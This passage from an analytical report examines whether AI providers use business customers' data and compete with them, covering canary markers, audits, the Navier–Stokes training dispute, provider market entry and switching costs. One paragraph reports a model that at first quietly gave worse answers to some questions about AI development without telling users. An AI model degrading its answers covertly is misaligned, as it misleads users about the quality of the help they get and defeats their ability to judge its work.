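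Computer scientists call such sentences canaries. Draftwell could also plant a different canary in each place from which its code might escape, such as the business account and a contractor's copy, to learn which place the text came from.

However, the marker has to leave a trace in the model, and one copy probably won't, judging by the experiments of Wei and colleagues. Draftwell's agent might resend it hundreds of times, but that won't help if the provider removes duplicates. Developers also filter out text that looks like gibberish, as random words do, and software that strips out secrets might remove a marker that resembles a password. A more natural sentence would be more likely to survive, but a model could more easily predict it without having seen it.

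A provider could also rewrite the material before training, for example by having a model turn engineers' sessions into new practice problems. This would remove the canary but keep much of the know-how. Finding a canary would therefore give Draftwell excellent evidence that its data was used, but Draftwell would learn very little from not finding one.

### What audit reports certify

Providers usually answer questions about trust with audit reports. The most common is SOC 2, in which an independent accountant examines whether a company's controls meet a set of criteria. The criteria always cover security, but confidentiality and privacy are optional. For a "Type 2" report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, typically several months. Companies can also be certified under ISO 27001 as having a proper system for managing information security.

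These reports are useful evidence about the risk of a stranger getting into Northmoor's stored claims, but they provide much less evidence about what the provider itself does with them. ISO 42001, a newer standard for managing AI, is more relevant to that question because its controls include a process for recording where data came from. But certification covers the management system, not the contents of any particular model's training data. None of the three requires an auditor to search that data for customers' material.

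A SOC 2 report could give a customer part of the answer if one of the provider's listed controls was the filter that keeps business accounts out of training, and the auditor tested it. Customers can generally read the full report under a confidentiality agreement, so Northmoor's vendor could check whether the control was listed and, if not, ask why.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University and one of the two mathematicians in Chavez's example, asked OpenAI whether it had trained on his work. He was better placed than most customers to get an answer because he knew exactly what he had typed in, could judge the result that worried him, and was speaking to OpenAI's researchers by phone.

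Buckmaster had been working with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, on equations that describe how fluids move. The famous open question was whether the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly reaches infinite speed. They used several AI models and put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. On 15 August they found a blowup for the Euler equations, a simpler version without viscosity, in a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force.

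OpenAI gave its own account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). It had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million award, had been solved, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. By 5 September its agents had found a blowup for the full Navier–Stokes equations, also with a smooth outside force.

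#### Two questions and two answers

On a call the next day, Buckmaster asked whether the model had been trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, he wrote that he was told the model did not consult users' data, and that he got no response when he asked again about training. The reply left his main question open, because a model that doesn't look up users' data could still have learned from drafts it was trained on weeks earlier.

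OpenAI's first public statement, on 8 September, said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that they had accessed "no specific user data" to solve the problem. OpenAI was less sure about training. It said the pair's data was unlikely to have contributed, but "we cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, confirmed that the company uses feedback and de-identified data to improve ChatGPT and Codex, and said that every company that makes such models does the same, according to *your data never left your computer* (2026), a blog post that argues for keeping data on one's own machine.

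A day later, the company told The New York Times "categorically" that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex during the previous two months could have affected the system, through training or otherwise, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

The second statement is firmer than the first but covers less. Its denial goes back two months, to early July, so it covers the August breakthrough, the most valuable thing in the drafts, but not the earlier part of a project that had lasted about a year. It also covers only Buckmaster and Codex, whereas the first statement covered both men and all of OpenAI's products. The two statements are therefore compatible, and the doubt OpenAI expressed about older data still stands.

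OpenAI gave no reason for the two-month limit in its quoted denial. Perhaps it takes the company longer than that to prepare users' data and train a model on it. That would make the denial quite believable, but it would also mean that the older sessions could have been used in training.

#### What kind of account it was

Which terms applied depends on the type of account, and Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* says it is unclear whether Buckmaster used Codex under an enterprise agreement or as an individual. He paid for the tools from his research funds, but that doesn't settle the question, because people also pay for personal accounts. If the account was personal, its training setting would matter, because OpenAI trains on data from personal accounts unless the user opts out. Neither side has made that setting public.

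The pair thought their prompts were private, according to Scientific American. If they had personal accounts with the usual settings, they were wrong, and OpenAI was allowed to train on the drafts. Even proof that it trained on them would not show that it broke its terms with anyone.

#### Whether the proofs give an answer

People on both sides compared the two results for signs of influence. For the Euler equations, OpenAI's agents found a blowup with no outside force, which is a different theorem from the one Buckmaster and Alpöge proved. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, said the model had reached it by totally different means. But OpenAI's solution to the full Navier–Stokes problem followed a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes,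 one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, reported that the two sides had an "almost identical" solution to one part of the problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the approaches appeared to be different, but Buckmaster disputes this.

Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI had used an outside force, because he knew of almost nobody else attacking the problem that way. But OpenAI could have reached the method in other ways, which weakens this evidence. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the method came from published work by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and that both teams relied heavily on their work. OpenAI's agents could read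 a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI also says it assigned groups of agents to every version of the official problem, including the two that allow an outside force. The method could also have reached OpenAI by word of mouth, because Buckmaster had heard that news of the pair's progress had reached the company.

OpenAI can't use the proofs to show that its model wasn't trained on the drafts either. It cited the differences between the proofs as reassurance, but a model that got better at fluid equations by training on the drafts might well write a different proof.

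The methods described above would not have helped Buckmaster either. The model was internal, so he could not have tested it for his drafts, even if he had planted a marker in them.

He says he does not know whether OpenAI used the data and that he is not accusing anyone. Popular AI, a newsletter that promotes running models locally, also found no evidence that the drafts trained the model (*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, 2026). The public record doesn't show a breach of business terms either. But an expert with a precise question could not check the answer, and OpenAI at first said it could not be sure.

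#### A second mathematician

Andreas Thom, of the Technical University of Dresden, had asked OpenAI much the same thing a few weeks earlier. On 1 August the company had announced that its Astra model had settled ten open problems. One was the construction of a non-sofic group, an algebraic object that mathematicians had not known to exist. Thom and a colleague had spent months using ChatGPT to work on related questions. He was surprised that Astra had taken the same approach as his research, when most specialists favoured another.

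Thom asked two OpenAI researchers whether those conversations had entered the training data, and whether the system could access them while it worked. The one-line reply was that this had not happened, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026). Thom first took this as an answer to both questions. After reading the Navier–Stokes statement, he concluded that the reply had covered only direct access, and in hindsight called it dishonest. He had turned off the use of his chats for training on 29 June, but the setting doesn't affect earlier chats, and a user can't verify that it works.

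Thom doesn't claim to have proof, and there is also an innocent explanation. OpenAI acknowledged that the result drew heavily on earlier work by Thom and another mathematician, Gábor Kun, according to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge. Thom's best point is that "de-identified" data can still contain a mathematical idea, because removing the name does not remove the idea.

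### Records and outside audits

Thom wants OpenAI to disclose the relevant datasets and the basis for its denial, and Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation. Publishing the datasets would be a bad idea if they contain other people's conversations, and Thom only needs someone he trusts to search them for his own.

An investigator with full access could check the account records to see which terms and settings applied, and search the training data for the drafts. If the drafts weren't there, that would clear OpenAI of training the model on them, which a press statement can't do. If they were there, it would be much harder to tell whether they had affected the model, since the only direct test is to train it again without them.

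De-identification makes such a search harder. Removing the link between a conversation and an account protects the user's privacy, but it also removes the easiest way to tell whose conversation it was. That may be why OpenAI could not rule out a contribution at first. An investigator could still look for distinctive passages, such as a long formula from an unpublished draft, if nobody had rewritten them.

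A provider could avoid the problem by recording, from the start, the type of account each item of training data came from and the permission that allowed its use, without the customer's name. It could also store fingerprints, which are short codes computed from passages of text that contain no readable text themselves. Northmoor could then compute the codes for its own settlement notes and have an auditor look for matches. Changing one letter of a passage changes its code, so the scheme would catch copies better than paraphrases.

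Current law requires much less. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on, and the official template has a section for data from users. Northmoor could learn from such a summary that a provider trains on some users' conversations, but not whether a handler's were among them.

Willison's more basic complaint is that outsiders don't know what providers mean when they say they use data to "improve model performance". He once asked someone at OpenAI whether a secret access key accidentally included in a Codex session might later appear in an answer to another user. The person assured him that the company takes great pains to prevent this, but didn't say how. A plain description of which data goes into which kind of training would require a provider to give up some secrecy, though far less than opening its datasets would.

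The most practical audit for business customers would examine the provider's data pipeline rather than the model. The auditor would open ordinary business accounts, put markers into them, and some months later search everything the provider had prepared for training. This avoids most of the weaknesses of canaries, because the markers only have to reach the datasets, not be memorised by a model. The auditor would have to repeat the audit as products changed, and it would catch a faulty filter more readily than deliberate fraud, since a provider could hide a dataset from the auditor.

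## When the provider competes with its customers

Even if an auditor proved that nothing of Draftwell's had entered the provider's training data, the provider could launch a rival design tool a month later. Provider entry means a provider's launch of a product that competes with its customers' products, and it doesn't require training on their data. The provider has to decide that a market is worth entering and then build something good enough to sell. Three kinds of information could help:

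- Customers' confidential content. Draftwell's code would show the provider how to build a drawing exporter, and its engineers' corrections would show which parts are hard to get right.
- Sales figures and usage totals. Suppose Draftwell also builds the provider's model into its own product, so that users can describe a room and get a first drawing. The provider charges by the token, so it can see how quickly this feature is catching on without reading a single prompt.
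- What anyone can see. Draftwell publishes its prices, its users post reviews, and the provider can buy a copy of the software.

Usage totals mainly help a provider decide what to build, while confidential content would help it build the product. The business contracts restrict the use of content fairly tightly but probably leave providers free to learn who uses what and how much. Providers can also learn from public sources such as reviews, which nobody would want to outlaw. A customer therefore has a much stronger complaint if the provider relied on confidential content, but the customer can't tell whether it did from the launch of a rival product.

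### Replacement through knowledge acquisition

Dinneen and Vagle use the term "replacement through knowledge acquisition" only when a provider enters its customers' market by exploiting what it has learned from their use of its models. They fear a loop in which customers' information improves the models, the models' lead over open-weight ones grows, and customers come to depend on them more and so hand over more information. They fear that the provider would eventually know enough about the customers' trade to take it over.

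They distinguish covert from overt ways for a provider to get a customer's information. A provider acts covertly if it breaks its contract, or uses a gap in it, without the customer's knowledge. If the provider acts overtly, the customer knows and may agree willingly, because the provider pays for the information or offers a specialised model trained on it. Or the customer may give in because the provider has made access to its model conditional on sharing and no other model is good enough.

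They cite Anthropic's June 2026 rule on storing prompts as an example of this kind of pressure, and take it as a sign that a provider with an unmatched model can change its terms. The example is weak because Anthropic ruled out training on the prompts and soon softened the rule.

Dinneen and Vagle think the most exposed firms are those that send the provider what they sell, such as software companies and law firms. A provider that linked prompts from many of a firm's employees could also learn more about the firm than any one of them knows. Dinneen and Vagle expect manufacturers to become exposed later, if factories license robots that record how the work is done.

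Investors have valued the labs on the assumption of very rapid growth, which will require new markets. This gives the labs a motive to compete with their customers. The Information's *Anthropic Is Pushing New Products, and Big Discounts* reports that, to justify its valuation, Anthropic has to show that it can expand in other fields as it did in coding. But this motive would push a provider into profitable markets even if it had learned nothing from its customers.

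Dinneen and Vagle concede that it is unclear whether any lab does this now, that the knowledge needed to compete may be too tacit to piece together from prompts, and that competition among providers may leave none of them able to force customers to share. As evidence that replacement has begun, they mention startups that lost out when OpenAI added features to ChatGPT. Those cases are evidence that OpenAI entered the startups' markets, but they don't show where it got its ideas.

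### Coding

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the largest case so far of a provider competing with its customers. Released in February 2025, it competes with tools such as Cursor, Windsurf and Replit, whose makers buy access to Anthropic's models. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) puts Claude Code's annualised revenue at $2.5 billion by February 2026 and its share of the market for AI programming tools at 54%. Anthropic is therefore both an important supplier to these companies and their largest competitor.

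Anthropic has since moved into other fields. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) summarises a June report in which The Information, a technology news site, counted 13 industry-specific tools, starting with Claude Code. The latest were for financial services, legal work and small businesses. According to the report, Anthropic used to tell customers before launching a product that might compete with theirs, but no longer always does. Anthropic did not immediately reply to PYMNTS.

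Anthropic could see that programmers would pay for a tool like Cursor without knowing Cursor's secrets. It employs many programmers itself, and Cursor's success was public. Anthropic also knew how much the makers of coding tools were spending on its models, which would have been a good sign of demand. But some of the most useful information stayed with Cursor, which records whether users accept its suggestions.

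Once a provider has entered a market, it also needs its rivals' data less, because it can collect data from its own product. For example, programmers produce usage traces when they use Claude Code, and Anthropic may train on some of them.

### Design

Figma sells software for designing websites and apps. It had worked closely with Anthropic to build Anthropic's models into its products, according to *Anthropic CPO leaves Figma's board*. Mike Krieger, until recently Anthropic's chief product officer, sat on Figma's board.

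Krieger resigned from Figma's board on 14 April 2026. Three days later, Anthropic announced Claude Design, which came from a team he co-led and seemed to compete with Figma's software. Konrad (2026) reports in *How A Board Departure And Product Launch Sparked An Anthropic And Figma Feud* that Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, spoke about both at a private event the following Monday. He called Krieger "awesome on the board", but said of Anthropic, "They were not consistently candid in their communications." Figma had planned to take part in the launch but pulled out when it learned that the tool would compete with its own, according to reporting by The Information cited in Shopifreaks' *Anthropic competes with the customers buying its AI models* (2026).

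In the quoted remarks, Field complained about a lack of candour and did not accuse Anthropic of using Figma's data. A director can learn far more about a company's plans than a provider could work out from the company's prompts, and AI contracts don't cover what is said in a boardroom. None of these reports suggests that Krieger passed anything on. But a company that worries about what its provider knows should consider partnerships and board seats as well as prompts.

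The launch made other customers nervous. The head of AI at Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, said some companies had perhaps been too trusting, according to 凤凰网科技's *抢伙伴业务、倡导封闭AI生态，硅谷掀起反Anthropic风潮* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Founders and software executives told the newspaper they were turning to cheaper models after seeing Anthropic launch competing tools.

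Some customers feared that the prompts Anthropic had begun storing in June would help it build more such products. According to 卜, in *“不作死就不会死”，硅谷开始反Anthropic，Claude产品被强令封杀*, another summary of the same report, Anthropic's spokesperson replied that staff could not read the stored conversations and that the company had promised not to train on them. However, Anthropic's rules let approved reviewers open conversations that its software has flagged. The reply addresses confidential content but not usage totals or Field's complaint that Anthropic was not open about its plans.

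Some companies help a competitor reach their own users. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, an AI "teammate" that works inside Slack, the workplace chat service owned by Salesforce. Salesforce promoted it. *Salesforce employees are confused about why the company is promoting a competitor* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some employees worried that Claude Tag competed with the company's own assistants, Slackbot and Agentforce. Salesforce could presumably have kept Claude Tag out of Slack, but its customers might then have used Claude somewhere else.

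### Legal work

On 17 September 2026, OpenAI released Astra for Law, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model for law firms and legal software companies, as Reuters' *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (2026) reported. It combines the model with an index of American cases, statutes and regulations, and with instructions for legal analysis and writing. According to InternetUA, Anthropic had already been releasing tools for lawyers since January, and Google had expanded its own legal offering in August.

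Harvey and Legora, which sell AI tools to law firms, were already OpenAI's customers. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) presents the new product as something they can build on. But OpenAI also offered it directly to selected law firms, the kind of customers Harvey and Legora want.

In this case, OpenAI has said that some of the know-how came from working with Sullivan & Cromwell, Latham & Watkins and several other large firms to test and develop legal applications. This resembles the willing version of Dinneen and Vagle's overt route, except that the help came from lawyers rather than from the software companies that OpenAI would compete with. OpenAI could ask lawyers directly what they want from an AI tool, something Harvey may have spent years learning.

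Harvey's public response was friendly. Six days after the launch, its president, Gabe Pereyra, praised GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In November OpenAI let all ChatGPT Enterprise customers request access to Astra for Law. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) advertises that the product came first on a benchmark named after Harvey and did well on another that Harvey helped develop. Singh thought evaluations were the most revealing material, yet Harvey chose to put its name to tests that OpenAI can use to show how good its own product is. Harvey may gain more from setting the industry's standard than it loses by helping a competitor.

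### Did customers' data help build these products?

None of the reports on these launches contains evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI used a business customer's confidential content to build a competing product. The launches fit Dinneen and Vagle's prediction that software and law would be the most exposed fields. But current models are particularly useful for code and text, and companies already pay a great deal for programming and legal work, so a provider would probably have entered the same markets even if it had never looked at a customer's prompt.

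A launch soon after a customer's success is weak evidence that the provider used the customer's data, because success also attracts ordinary competitors. Better evidence would be an internal document explaining why the provider chose the market, or a feature that solves an obscure problem in a way previously found only in the customer's private code.

Someone at Anthropic probably looked at usage totals to see which kinds of customer were spending most before the company decided what to build. That would be normal business practice, though there is no public evidence of it.

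### Amazon and its sellers

Regulators and economists have studied the same conflict at Amazon for years. Amazon sells goods itself and also runs the marketplace where independent sellers offer theirs, so it can see how well every seller's products are doing.

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened a formal investigation into Amazon in July 2019. In November 2020 it reached the preliminary view that Amazon's retail business fed sellers' private figures, including orders, revenues and the number of visits to each offer, into the automated systems that guided its decisions. The Commission said this let Amazon concentrate on products that other sellers had already shown would sell, without taking the risks that an ordinary retailer takes.

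Amazon disagreed, and the Commission never ruled that it had broken the law. The case ended in December 2022, when the Commission accepted binding commitments from Amazon. For five years, neither Amazon's staff nor its software may use private data from independent sellers' activity to compete with them, including through Amazon's own-brand products.

Dinneen and Vagle describe the accusation against Amazon as replacement through knowledge acquisition "in miniature". But the accusation concerned sales figures, which Amazon could use to decide what to sell. Amazon didn't need to learn how to make a kettle, because it could buy the kettle from the manufacturer. A promise like Anthropic's not to train on customer content would not have protected Amazon's sellers. Amazon's commitments also cover data derived from sellers' activity, while the AI contracts mostly leave derived data out of their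 definitions of customer content.

Totals can be as revealing as individual figures when one company accounts for nearly all of the total. In April 2020 The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon staff had looked at sales data for a car-boot organiser before Amazon launched its own version. Amazon's rules let staff use combined figures for products with more than one seller, but one small company, Fortem, had made nearly all the sales of this one. Amazon said it banned the use of individual sellers' data and would investigate. An AI provider's combined figures for "insurers that send photographs of swollen floorboards" could likewise reveal Northmoor's data if Northmoor were the only such insurer.

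The best-known study of Amazon's choices is *Competing with Complementors* (2018), by the economists Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu. They recorded more than 160,000 products offered by independent sellers and checked them again ten months later. Amazon had begun to sell about 3% of them itself. It tended to choose popular, well-reviewed products and to avoid those that needed more effort from a seller to build up sales. After Amazon began selling a product, shipping became cheaper and demand for the product rose, but the sellers it now competed with became less inclined to expand on its marketplace.

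This doesn't show that Amazon used private data. Zhu and Liu found a clear pattern in Amazon's choices using information that any shopper could see. Private figures might have made those choices more accurate, but a company without them could also have looked for well-reviewed products near the top of the sales rankings.

The most useful finding for an AI company's customers may be that Amazon avoided products that took a lot of effort. According to PYMNTS, some firms that build on Anthropic's models say they can compete with it because their products fit their industries' practices and requirements. Tailoring products this way takes long, dull work, which may deter AI providers too. This protection may not last, because AI agents are making software much cheaper to build.

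### Sharing data with a rival that could hire experts

*Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) analyses a firm that must decide whether to give its data to an AI platform that competes with it. In the model, the firm may even be willing to pay the platform to take the data.

The firm produces content, such as articles or videos, and first chooses what fraction *d* of its data to share with the platform. The platform then chooses an amount *x* to buy from outside experts. Each user wants one item, and goes to the firm only if the platform got that item from neither the firm nor the experts. The firm's share of users is therefore (1 − *d*)(1 − *x*).

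In the paper's example, the platform and the firm would each earn 1 if they attracted every user. A full set of expert data costs 0.32, and the firm pays the platform 0.1 per unit to accept its data. If the firm shares nothing, the platform buys the full set from the experts, attracts every user and makes 1 − 0.32 = 0.68, while the firm makes nothing.

Suppose the firm shares some data first. This wins the platform a fraction *d* of the users, so it can use expert data to win only the remaining 1 − *d*. A unit of expert data is then worth 1 − *d* to the platform but still costs 0.32. Once the firm has shared 68%, the value of expert data equals its cost, and the platform has no reason to buy any. The firm keeps 32% of the users, pays 0.068 for the data it shared, and is left with 0.252. The platform gets 0.68 from its users plus the firm's payment of 0.068, or 0.748.

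Both do better because the platform no longer spends 0.32 on data that would duplicate the firm's. The firm gets most of that saving, and the platform gets the rest through the payment. If the firm paid nothing, it would keep the full 0.32, but the platform would make only 0.68, the same as it could make without the deal. This is why Taitler and colleagues find that both sides gain only when the firm pays. Sharing less would not help the firm. If the platform still bought expert data, the firm's best option would be to share 45%, which would leave it with about 0.20.

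The firm in this example shares its content deliberately. It knows how much it is giving away, the price, and what the platform will do if it refuses. The platform has also agreed in advance to take whatever the firm offers. Northmoor and Draftwell instead reveal know-how as a by-product of using a service, to a provider that has promised not to train on it. The model therefore gives no reason to think that leaks are good for them.

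It does show that refusing to share protects a firm only if its know-how is expensive to replace. OpenAI could get help from law firms whether or not Harvey gave it anything. If the experts in the example charged 0.5 instead of 0.32, the firm would have to share only half its data and would end up with 0.45. A provider that wanted Northmoor's skill with water damage could hire a few experienced claims handlers, so refusing to share would protect Northmoor only if it knew things those handlers didn't.

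Competitors can also share data with each other on terms that benefit them all. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) proposes contracts that give each firm enough of the others' data to keep its market share relative to theirs, while all of them make better predictions. Ten insurers could in theory pool their water-damage claims data this way. These firms would agree on what each gets back, but a customer whose corrections improved a provider's product would have no such agreement.

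### Favouring one's own application

A provider can also harm a competing customer without learning anything from it. Besanson models a provider that sells access to its AI and also has its own application. The provider can give its rivals slower answers, lower limits on how much text they can send, or later access to new features, all of which are harder to notice than a price increase. Draftwell's users would find its drawing feature slow and might switch to the provider's tool without knowing what caused the slowdown.

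This has a cost, because a rival that gets poor service may close or buy from someone else, and the provider then loses what the rival was paying. Besanson expresses the difference in quality between what the provider gives its own application and what it gives its rivals as:

gap = [*w* × *m* × *S* × (1 − *S* + *s*) − *p* × *n* × *e* / *q*] ÷ *k*

The first part of the bracket is the provider's gain from taking users from its rivals. It depends on how much an application's quality comes from the model (*w*), the profit margin on the provider's application (*m*), and the market shares of that application (*S*) and of each rival (*s*). The second part is the revenue the provider loses when rivals leave, which depends on the price of access (*p*), the probability that a rival buys it (*n*), how sensitive that probability is to quality (*e*), and the quality that rivals get (*q*). The last term,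 *k*, reflects how expensive quality is to provide. The provider favours its own application when the first part is larger than the second, so its incentive to do so grows with its profit margin and shrinks when rivals can easily go elsewhere.

Besanson describes two related methods. An assistant that chooses tools for its user can send more of the work to its owner's tools. A provider can also keep its best model for itself and selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Besanson accepts that such a restriction may benefit society if the model is dangerous.

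The paper also estimates the gap for real companies, but these estimates are unreliable. For Google, it gives a gap of about 0.27, using 0.8 for *w*, 0.4 for *m* and 1 for *k*. The formula can't produce that figure. Market shares can't add up to more than 1, so *S* × (1 − *S* + *s*) can't be more than 0.5, and the first part of the bracket can't be more than 0.16 before subtracting the lost revenue. Besanson calls such numbers a comparison of risks under stated assumptions rather than measurements, but they don't seem to follow from those assumptions.

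About 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses and the API, so it would have little reason to annoy those customers to help its consumer app. The risk of favouritism is greater in coding, because Claude Code competes directly with companies that buy the same models. As of April 2026, Besanson had found no public evidence that Anthropic favoured Claude Code, and proposed testing for it by comparing the speed and features that Claude Code and rival tools get.

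Two months later, Anthropic showed that a provider can reduce quality selectively. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash within hours of Fable 5's release over a buried paragraph about the model's limits. According to 卜, the model at first gave worse answers to some questions about AI development without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, but continued to refuse the requests it flagged. It said it wanted to stop foreign adversaries from creating serious security risks. That may well be true, and the episode does not show that Anthropic slowed down a rival coding tool. But before this change, users could not tell from an answer that Anthropic had made it worse, as Besanson's mechanism requires.

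#### What the single-provider assumption does

Besanson's model has only one provider. A rival that gets poor service can leave, but the model treats moving to another provider the same as closing down, so nobody can win Draftwell's business by promising better service. In reality, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell capable models to businesses, and each has a reason to welcome customers that another has treated badly.

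Besanson defends the assumption by arguing that many customers depend on one provider in practice, because they have built their products around its model. Besanson also concedes that software for switching between models weakens the provider's incentive. So the danger is greatest for a company whose product works well with only one model. Some of Anthropic's customers already advertise a choice of models as an advantage over Anthropic's own tools, according to PYMNTS. That doesn't establish whether they could move their work at a reasonable cost, which Besanson's result depends on heavily.

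### Who gains when a provider enters

A competing product from the provider is bad for Draftwell but may be good for the architects who buy design software. They get another product to choose from, and Draftwell has to improve its own or charge less. Dinneen and Vagle accept that the benefits of such competition may justify the failure of established firms. Partly for this reason, they warn against regulating providers' entry into their customers' markets too early. They also expect American courts to treat most such entry as ordinary competition.

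There are some signs that buyers benefit. The Information reports that Anthropic is offering big discounts as it pushes into new fields. A provider's entry also doesn't always drive out existing companies. Revenue at Rogo and Hebbia, which sell AI tools for finance, has been rising despite the threat from Claude's finance tools, according to a headline in The Information. In such a fast-growing market, a company's revenue can rise even as it loses market share.

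The benefits could shrink later. Amazon's sellers became less keen to expand after Amazon entered their markets, and software founders may likewise avoid an idea if they expect their provider to copy it as soon as it succeeds, which would leave buyers with fewer new products. If a provider drove out its rivals by giving them poor service, buyers would lose choice without getting a better product. But a provider that wins because its tool is better or cheaper, and that built it without using anyone's secrets, is competing as other software companies do.

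Northmoor would benefit at first. A provider is far more likely to sell claims software than to start an insurance company, so the threat is to Northmoor's software vendor. If the provider offered a better claims tool, Northmoor could switch to it or use it to bargain with the vendor. But if it switched, the handlers' corrections, many of which may now reach only the vendor, would go straight to the provider.

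## Bargaining power and the cost of changing provider

Being able to switch also limits what a provider can demand of Northmoor. A customer's bargaining power depends on its outside option, the best alternative it has if it walks away from a deal. Northmoor is in a much stronger position if another model would do the job almost as well than if it would have to go back to assessing every claim by hand.

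A customer's bargaining position can weaken after it signs a contract. The customer may write procedures, train staff and build software around one model, and some of that work will be useless with any other. Economists call it hold-up when the provider then imposes worse terms. The customer would have refused those terms at the start, but refusing them now means losing the work that can't be reused.

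### How much worse the terms can get

A simple bound shows how far a provider can go before the customer does better by leaving:

largest worsening of terms = quality gap + switching cost

The quality gap is how much more the customer gains from its current provider's model than from the best alternative, after subtracting the price of each. The switching cost is what the customer must spend or lose to change providers.

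Suppose Northmoor has replaced its vendor's button with its own claims tool and buys a model directly from a provider for £1 million a year. The model saves Northmoor £3 million a year before the fee, a net gain of £2 million a year. The best alternative costs the same but would save only £2.8 million a year, and switching to it would cost a one-off £600,000.

Over two years, Northmoor gains £4 million by staying. If it leaves, it gains £3.6 million minus the £600,000 cost of switching, or £3 million. The provider can therefore take up to £1 million more over the two years by raising its price from £1 million to £1.5 million a year. It could have charged £400,000 of that from the start because its model is better. The other £600,000 is the hold-up, which the provider can charge only because Northmoor has built its tool around that model.

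If Northmoor plans five years ahead, the switching cost adds only £120,000 a year to what the provider can charge, and Northmoor will leave if its annual bill rises by more than £320,000.

The same bound applies to a demand for data. Suppose the provider keeps the price the same but insists on training its models on the handlers' corrections, and Northmoor expects this to help competing insurers spot old water damage. Northmoor will complain but accept if it expects to lose £700,000 over two years as a result, and will leave if it expects to lose £1.5 million.

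The provider would often rather have the money. If it demands the corrections, it gives up £700,000 of the £1 million it could have charged, so it gains only if the corrections are worth more than that to it. One insurer's corrections may not be, especially if the model has already learned from several others. But a demand for data is harder for the customer to judge than a price increase, which appears on the invoice. Northmoor can only guess what sharing its corrections will cost, so it might agree to a demand it should have refused.

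Providers have reasons to stay below this bound. They want new customers, who will hear how they treated existing ones. They also tend to set the same terms for many customers, so they have to consider those who could leave most easily.

### What makes up the switching cost

Northmoor's £600,000 would consist of several kinds of work, and some of what it has built would move more easily than the rest.

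| Investment | What Northmoor can take with it | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tests | The text of both, and the past claims behind the tests | Instructions worded to suit one model's habits |
| Agent tools | Its own databases and software, and connections that follow a shared standard | Connections written for one provider's interface |
| Stored memory | Whatever it kept on its own systems or can export | Histories and notes held only in the provider's service |
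| Fine-tuned versions | The examples it supplied | The tuning, because a closed model's weights stay with the provider |
| Staff habits | General skill at checking a model's answers | Knowledge of where this particular model goes wrong |
| Security approval | Its own standards and checklists | The review of a new supplier, and the contracts |

Friedman calls the software and records around a model the "harness", and argues that a company that controls its harness can change provider more cheaply. But he points out that models differ in how they use tools, respond to prompts and format their answers, so moving a workflow can still take substantial engineering. Private tests are probably the most useful part of the harness to own. Without them, Northmoor wouldn't know how large the quality gap was, and it might stay with its provider only because it couldn't tell whether the alternative was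 safe.

Customers told Anthropic that adding another "trusted data vendor" is a lot of work, because they have to notify all their own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storing and auditing data. This security approval depends little on how good the model is, so a bank might stay with a slightly worse one for a year. The bank can avoid much of the work if its existing cloud company sells both models, but it then depends more on that company.

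A customer that stays with its provider also has to retest its prompts, and may have to rewrite some, when it moves to the provider's next model. The switching cost is therefore only the extra work that changing provider would involve, and it is lowest when the customer was about to upgrade anyway.

### Clauses against building a replacement

Northmoor might also consider training its own model on the answers it has been buying, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict this. According to Friedman, their terms prohibit customers from using outputs to reverse engineer the services or develop competing models. OpenAI makes exceptions for some classifiers and for customising OpenAI's own models. Google permits distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, where its service expressly offers it.

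Under OpenAI's contract, Northmoor owns the outputs and can use them to settle claims and keep them for its records. It can also train a model on its own claims files and the payments its handlers decided. The clause becomes a problem if Northmoor adds the hosted model's proposed payments and written reasons to the training data, which would be the quickest way to teach a smaller model to do the same job. Even then, a claims model that Northmoor never sold might not "compete" with a general-purpose service, and a program that only sorted claims into routine and suspicious might count as a permitted classifier.

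Some scholars doubt that courts would enforce these clauses. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued in a 2024 article on AI terms of use that copyright protects few model outputs, so a provider may have nothing to license. They thought American copyright law might also override a claim for breach of contract, and that clauses against competition had a weaker legal basis than clauses against harmful use. At the time, they knew of no provider that had sought damages or a court order over such terms, though some had suspended accounts.

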